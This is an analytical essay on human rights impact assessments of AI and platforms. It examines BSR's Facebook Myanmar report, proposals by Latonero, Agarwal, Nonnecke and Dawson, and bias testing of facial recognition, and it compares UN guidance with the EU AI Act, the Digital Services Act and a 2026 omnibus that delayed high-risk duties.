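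These gaps affected BSR's verdict on responsibility. For hate speech and incitement, BSR decided that Facebook was only linked to the harm, through users who broke its rules, so Facebook did not have to provide a remedy and BSR did not recommend one. BSR did hold that Facebook contributes to violations of free expression when it removes posts by mistake. By this reasoning, Facebook was more responsible for deleting a harmless post than for spreading a call to violence. Latonero and Agarwal miss this exception when they say BSR found that Facebook contributed to no harm at all.

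Ruggie, who drafted the Guiding Principles, took a different view. In a November 2018 comment that Latonero and Agarwal quote, he allowed that a company might unwittingly get a grave case wrong once or twice, but wrote that "persistent refusal" to change makes a finding that it contributed to the harm "inescapable". His view is more convincing, because Facebook had received specific warnings for years and its own software chose which posts people saw. BSR could defend its verdict if the ranking had made no real difference, but BSR did not check whether it had.

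Facebook published its response with BSR's report, so the response doesn't address later criticism. Warofka (2018), in *Facebook actions to prevent misuse of its platform in Myanmar*, wrote on the company's behalf that BSR had concluded "we weren't doing enough" before 2018. In the report, BSR is less blunt and attributes the view that earlier efforts fell short to stakeholders and to Facebook itself. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018), a legal commentary that calls BSR's report "anodyne", also contrasts the report's findings with the admission of fault that news outlets had described.

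BSR's best defence is its warning that attention to Facebook could distract from a government and an army that would not deal with the causes of the violence. In *Our Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in Myanmar*, Allison-Hope writes for BSR that carrying out the recommendations matters far more than the assessment. By then, Facebook had banned 20 individuals and organisations, including the army's commander-in-chief, and employed 60 Myanmar language experts to review content. It also reported that it had itself found 52% of the hate speech it removed in the second quarter of 2018, up from 13% two quarters earlier. That percentage leaves out hate speech that Facebook never removed, and none of these changes dealt with what News Feed promoted.

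### A better method

Latonero and Agarwal would begin with a baseline study before a company enters a market. Assessors would look at the country's laws, media and treatment of minorities, and choose indicators that later teams could track. If they found a "hot spot", as they would have in Myanmar, the company would have reason to redesign the product or stay out.

A written baseline before market entry might not have changed much. Facebook had clear warnings from 2015 and, by Latonero and Agarwal's account, all but ignored them. It also had no clear moment of entry into Myanmar, as a mining company has when it opens a mine, because phone shops were installing an app that Facebook offered around the world. A rule about market entry would need some other trigger, such as a number of users in a country. Still, a baseline would have made it harder for Facebook to claim it didn't know the risks,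 and Ruggie's test for contribution considers what a company knew or should have known.

The assessment needs computer scientists and social scientists as well as human rights experts, and people with local knowledge who can say which groups are at risk. Without technical knowledge, a team cannot recommend changes to the algorithm. Engineers would document their choices so that assessors could see, for example, whether the training data included people's religion or ethnicity. Latonero and Agarwal do not say how the team would measure what News Feed contributed. One way, which only Facebook could carry out, would be to show a random sample of users the posts in their feeds in chronological order and compare how much hate speech they see with how much other users see.

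The team would then repeat the work when designers change the system, when the company sells or deploys it somewhere new, and periodically while it is in use. The team cannot foresee before launch everything a system will do once engineers have updated it and users have adapted to it, and a study done after a genocide comes too late to help the people killed. Senior managers would have to make sure that engineering, policy and marketing teams all act on the findings.

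Assessors would also give priority to the worst-affected group, whose harm an average can easily hide. Suppose a system judges 1,000 people and makes mistakes on 1% of the 900 in the majority (9 people) and 20% of the 100 in a minority (20 people). The overall error rate is 2.9%, which sounds tolerable, but the minority, a tenth of the population, suffers more than two-thirds of the errors.

Latonero and Agarwal cite *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who tested how well software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ could tell men from women in photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians. The highest error rate among the three products was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Errors were most common for people who were both female and darker-skinned, so testing by sex or skin colour alone would have hidden part of the problem.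 These figures are now out of date, because all three products soon improved, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier. More recent testing has concentrated on matching faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has found that rates of false matches still vary with age, sex and region of birth, much more in some algorithms than in others.

Assessors must know who belongs to each group to compare them, and that can be dangerous. Myanmar's government made the Rohingya register as "foreigners" in the years before the killings. If Facebook had labelled its users by ethnicity to check for discrimination, it would have created a list that the army might have wanted. Assessors could instead study a small sample of volunteers, or examine the posts about a group without identifying its members, though both methods would reveal less.

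### Assessing the system or its effects

The algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is similar to the HRIA but narrower and more technical. In *Human Rights Implications of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), Brandie Nonnecke and Philip Dawson compare the two. Nonnecke directs a technology policy laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, and Dawson was a Carr Center fellow. They expanded the paper for the campaign group Access Now as *Human rights impact assessments for AI* (2022).

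An AIA usually starts from the system and its data. Assessors look for bias, unfairness or unexplainable decisions, then suggest technical adjustments. An HRIA starts from people's rights and covers the whole business, including where the company will use the system, what legal protection people have there and whether the place has a history of abuse. If facial recognition misidentifies people, for instance, an AIA will measure how often, while an HRIA should also examine whether fear of misidentification will keep people away from protests. A narrow AIA would also miss O'Neil's case of an algorithm that harms every group equally.

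The broader study, a human rights impact assessment (HRIA), takes more work. Nonnecke and Dawson accept that months of fieldwork make sense for a large project but would overwhelm a small one, so they suggest lighter HRIAs for lower risks. They want each kind of assessment to include elements of the other, so that assessors can trace a technical fault to the right it endangers. Besides Facebook's study in Myanmar, they discuss three schemes outside the European Union.

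| Scheme | How it worked | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions, in force since 2020 | Officials answer a questionnaire before developing a system, and its score determines safeguards such as peer review or human intervention | Departments had completed and published few assessments by the time of the paper |
| Microsoft's annual human rights report | The company discusses the effects of its technology and some of its responses | Nothing obliges it to publish the details or explain how it dealt with criticism from outside |
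| Sidewalk Labs' plan for a "smart city" in Toronto | Assessors studied more than 50 proposed digital tools before anyone had confirmed the project | The final report never came out |

Sidewalk Labs, an affiliate of Google's parent company, abandoned its plan. Nonnecke and Dawson cite the project as an example of early assessment, but they do not show that the assessment contributed to the decision to stop.

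Nonnecke and Dawson's seven recommendations are mostly for legislators and standards bodies. Large platforms should have to assess risks to internationally recognised rights and disclose what they did about them. Independent auditors should include people with human rights expertise. Where companies assess themselves, regulators should keep monitoring the product after its release, and evidence of harm should trigger an independent audit. People affected by a system should have a clear way to report problems. They also want a model method that connects technical performance with effects on people, public money for tools that detect bias, and travel subsidies for campaigners, who often can't afford to attend the meetings where technical standards are written, as companies can.

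### Paperwork as a shield

One objection is that companies that assess themselves will produce documents to hide behind, and both pairs of authors share this worry. Latonero and Agarwal warn that a bad HRIA can become a "shield", because the company can point to it as proof that it takes rights seriously. Nonnecke and Dawson add that technology firms will probably run most AIAs, since they know their systems best, and so will influence what the assessments cover. A developer that rates its own product's risk may call it low-risk and avoid further scrutiny.

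Hiring an outsider is not enough to solve this. BSR was a separate organisation with editorial control, and it still left out the ranking algorithm. Profit does not fully explain the problem either, because Canadian departments had no shareholders and still completed few of the assessments their government required. Assessments take time and may produce unwelcome findings, so an organisation will often skip them if it faces no consequences.

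Publishing an assessment lets outsiders identify its gaps. Facebook released BSR's report in full, so Latonero and Agarwal could show what it lacked. Nobody can do that with the Toronto study because its full text is not public. A published assessment also records what the company that commissioned it knew, so it can later be used as evidence against that company.

Outside testing can do more, at least where outsiders can use the product. After *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Inioluwa Deborah Raji tested the three companies' software again. The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from about 35% to 17% at IBM, from about 35% to 4% at Face++, and from 21% to under 2% at Microsoft. They also tested two companies that the first study had not covered, and found rates of 31% at Amazon and 23% at Kairos. The lower rates at the companies named in the first study suggest that public embarrassment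 brought about the improvement, though a comparison of five companies is not conclusive. These tests were possible because anyone could send photographs to the products and count the mistakes. They would not have worked on Facebook's News Feed, because nobody outside the company could see what it had shown 20 million people in Myanmar.

Latonero and Agarwal suggest that campaigners carry out their own human rights impact assessments when a company refuses to, and that governments consider making due diligence compulsory. For a platform, compulsory due diligence would have to include access to internal data. The objection therefore holds for voluntary, private self-assessment, but is much weaker against an assessment that the company must publish and an independent auditor can check against its records.

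### Where the state is the danger

Compulsory assessment depends on a government that wants companies to respect people's rights. Kızılkaya (2025), in *Surveillance Capitalism in Fragile Democracies*, studies Turkey and Hungary, where he finds that the governments themselves were dismantling the free press. He analysed documents and interviewed 24 journalists and media executives. He argues that independent journalists there face "dual domination". The state brings news organisations under its control and uses the law against the rest, and the market power of Google and other large platforms makes the state's pressure worse. For example, a news outlet that has lost advertisers for political reasons depends more on the readers a search engine sends, so a change in the search ranking can put it out of business.

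Interviews are a good way to learn how such pressure works in practice, but they are much weaker evidence of how much damage the government and the platforms each did, since the interviewees had suffered from both. Newspapers have also lost their advertising to platforms in countries where the government leaves the press alone, so a comparison with one of those countries would help to separate the two causes. Kızılkaya takes his theory from Zuboff and his idea of justice from Risse, so his agreement with them adds little independent support.

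Kızılkaya proposes legal protection for journalism as a global public good, and a worldwide civic alliance to enforce reforms that would hold platforms accountable. The governments of the countries where journalists most need that protection seem unlikely to grant it. In a commentary, Kızılkaya recounts how Turkey imprisoned Ekrem Imamoglu, the mayor of Istanbul and President Erdogan's strongest opponent, in March 2025. A government willing to do that could also use new powers over platforms against its critics. A civic alliance could press the platforms from countries with independent courts, but it could not free a jailed journalist in Turkey.

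An HRIA can still help a company decide which official demands to refuse and where to keep its data. But even good advice can conflict. Almost everyone BSR consulted wanted Facebook to put staff in Myanmar, because people who lived there would understand what they were reading. But the government could have threatened those employees or seized their equipment, and BSR doubted that Facebook could have banned the generals if it had had staff in the country. In February 2021 the commander-in-chief whom Facebook had banned took power in a coup, and within days the army ordered a block on Facebook. BSR had warned of retaliation but thought a complete block less likely because the government also relied on Facebook.

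## How do the proposals compare with UN and EU approaches?

Latonero and Agarwal ask governments to consider making human rights due diligence compulsory for companies that sell AI and public agencies that buy it. The United Nations has mostly recommended such measures, while the European Union has written some into law and then postponed several of them.

The papers take a good deal from the UN. Latonero and Agarwal base their account of corporate responsibility on the UN Guiding Principles. They follow David Kaye, the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression until 2020, in saying that a company should assess a system before buying or developing it. They also adopt the advice of B-Tech, the UN human rights office's project on technology companies, that the whole company should act on the findings.

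Their criticism of the UN approach concerns method. The Guiding Principles do not prescribe how to carry out an impact assessment, and the usual practice developed in industries such as mining and clothing, where companies do not update their products every week. They also cite Ruggie's warning that due diligence laws without specific requirements will encourage "self-defined standards and storytelling by firms".

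Evidence that the papers influenced the UN or the EU is hard to find. Ruggie's work on the Guiding Principles came years before the technology papers. The UN human rights office's report *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) came out six months after Latonero and Agarwal's paper and also recommends repeated assessments by experts from several disciplines. But its notes on due diligence cite Kaye and B-Tech, not the paper, so the similarity probably comes from shared sources. In the EU, the European Parliament added a rights assessment to the draft AI Act in 2023, after the Center's papers on the subject, but the timing doesn't show that the papers had any effect. The European Commission official who held a fellowship at the Center in 2024–25 arrived after the Act became law.

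### What the UN can require

The human rights treaties are binding, and OHCHR explains that a state that interferes with privacy must use the least intrusive option available. Courts can enforce such rights. OHCHR cites a Dutch ruling that banned a system for detecting welfare fraud because it infringed the right to privacy. The system combined records on work, housing, education, benefits and health insurance, and the authorities had aimed it at poor and minority neighbourhoods.

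The Guiding Principles and the reports of UN experts are guidance. Kaye's 2018 report to the General Assembly deals with AI in the "information environment", meaning the systems that select, rank and remove what people see online. It expanded a proposal for algorithmic impact assessments in public agencies to cover companies as well. OHCHR later cited the report in recommending that organisations publish their assessments and that states avoid systems nobody can audit. As of 2026, the report's clearest effect is on later UN documents.

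B-Tech explains how technology companies should apply the Guiding Principles. In a 2020 paper that Latonero and Agarwal cite, it warned that if a company keeps an assessment separate from the rest of its business, few employees will feel responsible for the risks it identifies. The advice is sensible, but in 2026 B-Tech still cannot inspect or fine companies.

OHCHR's 2021 report also called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition in public spaces, such as facial recognition by street cameras. The report said states should stop using it at least until the responsible authorities can show that it complies with privacy standards and has no significant accuracy or discrimination problems. OHCHR wanted a permanent ban on AI that cannot operate in compliance with human rights law. Biometric Update reports that the office called for moratoriums again in 2022. No binding UN rule had followed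 by 2026.

A moratorium has the considerable advantage of making the state prove its case before it uses the technology. But Ozer would ban face surveillance outright. The difference matters more as the software improves, because a government with accurate software could claim to have met several of OHCHR's conditions. It would still have to show that scanning a crowd was necessary and proportionate.

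The Council of Europe, a body of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in September 2024. Unlike Kaye's report, the convention is a treaty, so it can bind countries that ratify it. Those countries must assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They may either apply the treaty's duties directly to companies or address the risks from companies' use of AI by other means. The treaty does not cover activities that protect national security.

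### Facial recognition under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies directly in every member state. It bans some practices, including the use of AI to build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras, as Clearview did. It places duties on other practices that it classes as high-risk, but its high-risk category for remote biometrics excludes verification systems.

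The Act generally forbids police to use live facial recognition in publicly accessible places. Biometric Update recounts that the European Parliament had wanted a complete ban, but the final text has exceptions. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes them as three narrow exceptions that member states may permit:

- searching for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation
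- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

A member state must pass its own law before its police can use any of these. Otherwise the ban is complete there.

The ban covers only live identification. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act treats searches of recorded footage separately. The Act classes these searches as high-risk, so police may carry them out under certain conditions. The distinction has some basis, since a live match can lead to an arrest within minutes. But it may matter little to a protester whether the police identified them that afternoon or the next morning.

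### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act's nearest equivalent to an HRIA is the fundamental rights impact assessment. Article 27 places the duty to carry one out on the organisation that uses a high-risk system, not on its developer. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Recital 96 lists education, healthcare, social services and housing as examples of public services. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

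The organisation must complete the assessment before it first uses the system. It has to describe:

1. how it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will do so
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect
4. the specific harms they may suffer
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints

It then reports the results to the regulator and updates the information if circumstances change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, or on one by the system's provider.

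Article 27 addresses Latonero and Agarwal's complaint that assessments come too late, and its update requirement partly provides the continuing review they wanted. But most private employers don't have to carry out an assessment, even when they use high-risk software to choose between applicants. Organisations that do carry one out must describe the risks, partly using information from the seller, but Article 27 doesn't require them to test the software or publish the full assessment. OHCHR wants both the results and the response to them made public.

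### Platforms and consumer data

The Digital Services Act comes closer to the Myanmar case. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess "systemic risks" every year and before they launch features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The companies must consider how their recommendation algorithms contribute, take reasonable measures against the risks, and pay for an independent annual audit. They must also publish reports on this work, and approved researchers can request internal data.

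If these rules had applied to Facebook in Myanmar, its assessment would have had to cover News Feed, which BSR left out. But the Act covers only risks within the EU, so a European regulator could not have used it to make Facebook study how its ranking affected the Rohingya. Latonero and Agarwal's method can be applied in any country, but no regulator enforces it.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights names data protection as a human right, but the US Constitution does not, and American regulators have mostly treated corporate data collection as a consumer protection issue. According to the Carr-Ryan Center's outline of their conversation, Risse and Lex Zard, a fellow who wrote his doctoral thesis on online behavioural advertising, discussed human dignity as the foundation of the EU's approach and whether EU and US law treat data protection as a human right.

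Zard and Risse also discussed "consent or pay", Meta's offer to European users of a choice between a subscription and personalised advertising. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Meta under the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for the largest platforms, because it did not consider this a proper choice. Europe still relies on consent, which Ozer distrusts, but its regulators can reject a choice that gives people no acceptable way to refuse. This improves on American notice and choice, although it depends on someone bringing a case.

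### What applies in December 2026

The European Union's duties for high-risk uses of AI, in areas such as policing, hiring and credit, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, came into force a week earlier and postponed them. Lawmakers blamed late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
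|---|---|
| Limits on live facial recognition by police; ban on indiscriminate face scraping | In force since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | In force since 2 December 2026 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment and other duties for high-risk uses such as policing and hiring | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
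| Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act | In force |

By delaying the start date, the omnibus also gave sellers sixteen more months to bring high-risk systems to market before the duties begin. A system that reaches the market by then is exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

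It also weakened some duties. Organisations no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough. They only have to take measures to help staff learn about it. Equality bodies and other rights authorities must now request documents under the Act through the market regulator, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. The rights assessment is still required, but organisations may now reuse parts of the data protection assessments they already carry out. This saves work, but data protection officers may know little about, for example, how a housing system affects families with children.

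Other changes strengthen protection. The new ban on sexual images gives legal force to part of Madung's proposed right "not to be generated". The omnibus also lets more organisations use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough, provided they restrict access and delete the data afterwards. This eases the conflict between privacy and fairness that Xiang described, but holding such records is still risky.

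The AI changes are already in force. A separate omnibus would amend the EU's general data protection law, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that disagreement among governments had delayed a vote on it.

### A city police force buys live facial recognition

Suppose that a police force in an EU city buys cameras in December 2026 that compare passers-by with a watchlist.

Under the Guiding Principles, the seller should carry out due diligence before it signs. It should find out who will be on the watchlist, whether the police force has a record of discrimination, and whether officers might use the cameras at protests. It could then restrict those uses in the contract or the software, and decline the sale if it cannot prevent serious abuse. It should keep checking after delivery, because what it learns could change its status from being linked to harm to contributing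 to it. The Principles set no penalty for a seller that fails to do this, and the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet bind the seller.

EU law already demands much more of the police. Their country must have passed a law allowing live identification, and each use must serve one of the three permitted purposes. Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically targeting, according to the text of Article 5 reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company. They must weigh the harm they hope to prevent against the consequences for everyone else. They must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the same article.

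A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. The European Commission's *Recital 35* calls for "express and specific authorisation", normally in advance. In an emergency the police may start first, but they must apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data. They may not make a decision that harms someone based solely on a software match.

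Article 5 already applies and requires the assessment "as provided for in Article 27", but under the omnibus Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. The most natural reading is that police must do the assessment now and follow Article 27 on what it must contain, since lawmakers left the date for this part of Article 5 unchanged. A lawyer for a police force that had skipped the assessment would probably dispute that reading.

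Latonero and Agarwal do not discuss this purchase, so this paragraph applies their method to it. Before the city signed the contract, a team of technical, legal and social researchers would work with local groups to establish a baseline, recording whom the police already stop, how often complaints succeed, and which communities avoid the police. The team would ask the seller how it trained the software, then test the software on the city's own cameras, with separate results for combinations of age, sex and skin tone, such as older women with dark skin.

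Once the cameras were running, the team would count wrongful stops as well as matching errors. If 50,000 people passed in a day and the software raised a false alert for one in 10,000, officers could stop five innocent people without finding anyone on the watchlist. The team would repeat its work whenever the force changed the software, extended the watchlist or moved the cameras. If attendance at protests fell, the team would investigate whether the cameras were the reason.

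The proposed method would give the judge much better evidence than the six descriptions in Article 27. But it doesn't give anyone the authority to stop the police, which the judge has. A city would benefit from using both, and from finishing the baseline before it spends the money.

### Objections to the European model

Companies complain that the rules cost too much and overlap. The European Union conceded in the omnibus that the burden was "heavier than expected". A large platform with a high-risk AI feature may have to comply with data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the AI Act at once. Defenders of the omnibus reply that it reduces duplication, for instance by making the platform's existing risk assessment the starting point for examining AI built into it. They also maintain that the changes do not lower protection. That is hard to accept for the period of the delay, because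 a person harmed by a high-risk system in 2027 will lack safeguards that the original timetable promised. Waiting for standards may still produce better compliance later. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) cautions companies against treating the omnibus as a general pause.

Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, more than two years after the largest platforms came under its rules. The fine, against X, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data, not a failure to assess risks. Defenders can point to the omnibus, which lets the Commission's AI Office enter business premises, examine data and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. These powers cover AI in very large platforms and many systems that companies build on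 their own general-purpose models. They would rarely apply to a police force that bought cameras from a specialist firm. National authorities would remain responsible for such cases.

From a human rights perspective, the security exceptions are the most serious problem. The ban on live identification rules out routine scanning of crowds and requires independent approval for the uses it still allows, so the suggestion on Verfassungsblog that it may be "much ado about nothing" seems too harsh. The treatment of recorded footage is a bigger weakness. Police who search it do not have to follow the Act's high-risk rules until December 2027, although European data protection law for the police still requires their use of biometric data to be strictly necessary.

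In March 2025 the parliament of Hungary, one of the two countries in Kızılkaya's study, let police use facial recognition to identify people who had committed petty offences, including attendance at a banned Pride march. The AI Act's ban has no exception that would allow police to do this live, but it might not apply if they photographed the marchers and searched for their faces later.
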